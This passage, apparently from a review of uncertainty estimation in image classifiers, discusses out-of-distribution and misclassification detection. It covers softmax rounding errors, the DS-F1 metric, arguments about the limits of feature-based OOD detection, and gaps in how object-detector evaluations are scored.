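The same study found that, for the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the usual 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors in the softmax for 82% of the test images. High probabilities were rounded to exactly 1, so their order was lost. The AUROC for separating right answers from mistakes was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. A weak softmax baseline reported for an accurate network may therefore be the result of rounding errors. Researchers can avoid these errors by using 64-bit arithmetic or by dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax.

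#### Later work with one score or two

Later evidence supports much of this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores were best at detecting misclassified images for both VGG-13 and the vision transformer, although the best OOD detectors varied.

If different scores suit the two tasks, a system can use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an image only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. Their DS-F1 measure combines two quantities. Precision is now the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Suppose a test has 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and the system accepts 70 correctly labelled images, 5 mislabelled ones and 15 OOD images. The precision is 70/90, the recall is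 70/100, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.737.

DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds achieves. Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, because setting one threshold low enough removes that score's effect. Some of the reported advantage is therefore automatic. The advantage also depends on choosing the thresholds with the test labels, which a user doesn't have. It was notable on far-OOD images but marginal on near-OOD ones, which are harder to detect.

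Separate scoring can still mislead. In the same paper, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, was slightly more accurate than an ordinarily trained one and better at detecting MNIST digits, but worse at ranking its own mistakes. The ordinarily trained classifier did better on both joint measures.

### Whether classifiers can detect OOD images at all

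*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing in training a classifier only on ID classes makes it learn what distinguishes those classes from anything else. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label to choose, and scores based on features measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures the probability that the image comes from a different source.

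In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, but with dogs as the OOD set, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

A larger test gives stronger evidence. For each of several ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID from OOD images by their features, then tested it on further images from the same datasets. They treat its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and call the gap between that AUROC and 1 irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was over 0.05 even for their largest model, a version of DINOv2.

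Real detectors fell further short because the best features to use weren't known in advance. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the OOD images to select features, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But for one transformer, the features that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence in any single label. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

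#### Why a better model can detect worse

The argument also applies to generative models, because the likelihood of an image under the ID data isn't the probability that the image is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with ID data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that has learned the ID distribution exactly gives high scores to points near 0. Its AUROC is 0.855, because it also gives low scores to ID points far below 0. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher scores to smaller numbers, and its AUROC is 0.921.

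The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on sample OOD images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with an altered appearance.

#### How far the argument reaches

The word "irreducible" is too strong, because the limit applies to a linear classifier reading one layer of features, and a nonlinear classifier or a different layer might do better. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that, for four of their eight image-and-text models, the best detector was the only one that also examined separate patches of the image. This suggests that the summary features had lost some useful information.

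An imperfect detector can still be useful. The best detector for EVA02-L accepted 16.9% of NINCO images at the usual threshold, which is good enough for some purposes. Li, Lu and colleagues say that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their argument shows that training on ID classes can't guarantee OOD detection, but how badly detection fails depends on the network and the images.

Balachandran responds to them but doesn't dispute their conclusion. He describes his leaked memo class as a fault that a better test removes, but says the limit they describe remains on clean tests. He also found a similar gap in 19 clean settings, where a supervised reader of his detector's measurements had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 and no unsupervised detector matched it.

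The criticism is weaker if the aim is to catch wrong answers, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend. If the classifier is unsure how to label a photograph with several objects, that is then a good reason to check it. The dogs remain a problem, because the classifier will probably label an image with a cat's features as a cat, and be as confident as it is for real cats.

### Objects that never get a score

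Object detectors draw a labelled box around each object they find. The OOD score applies only to these boxes, so AUROC leaves out any unknown object that the detector misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that draws a box for a nonexistent car and misses the camels in the picture. The AUROC and FPR@95 include the false car but not the camels.

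In one standard test, a network trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the OOD images, so the published measures used only the other 41%. Montoya and colleagues therefore also measured the share of labelled unknown objects that the methods found and flagged as unknown. It was about 14% for objects similar to the training classes and 3% to 9% for the most distant ones. Similar objects were easier to find, though the networks also mistook them for known classes more often. AUROC and FPR@95 showed no clear difference between the sets of similar and distant objects.
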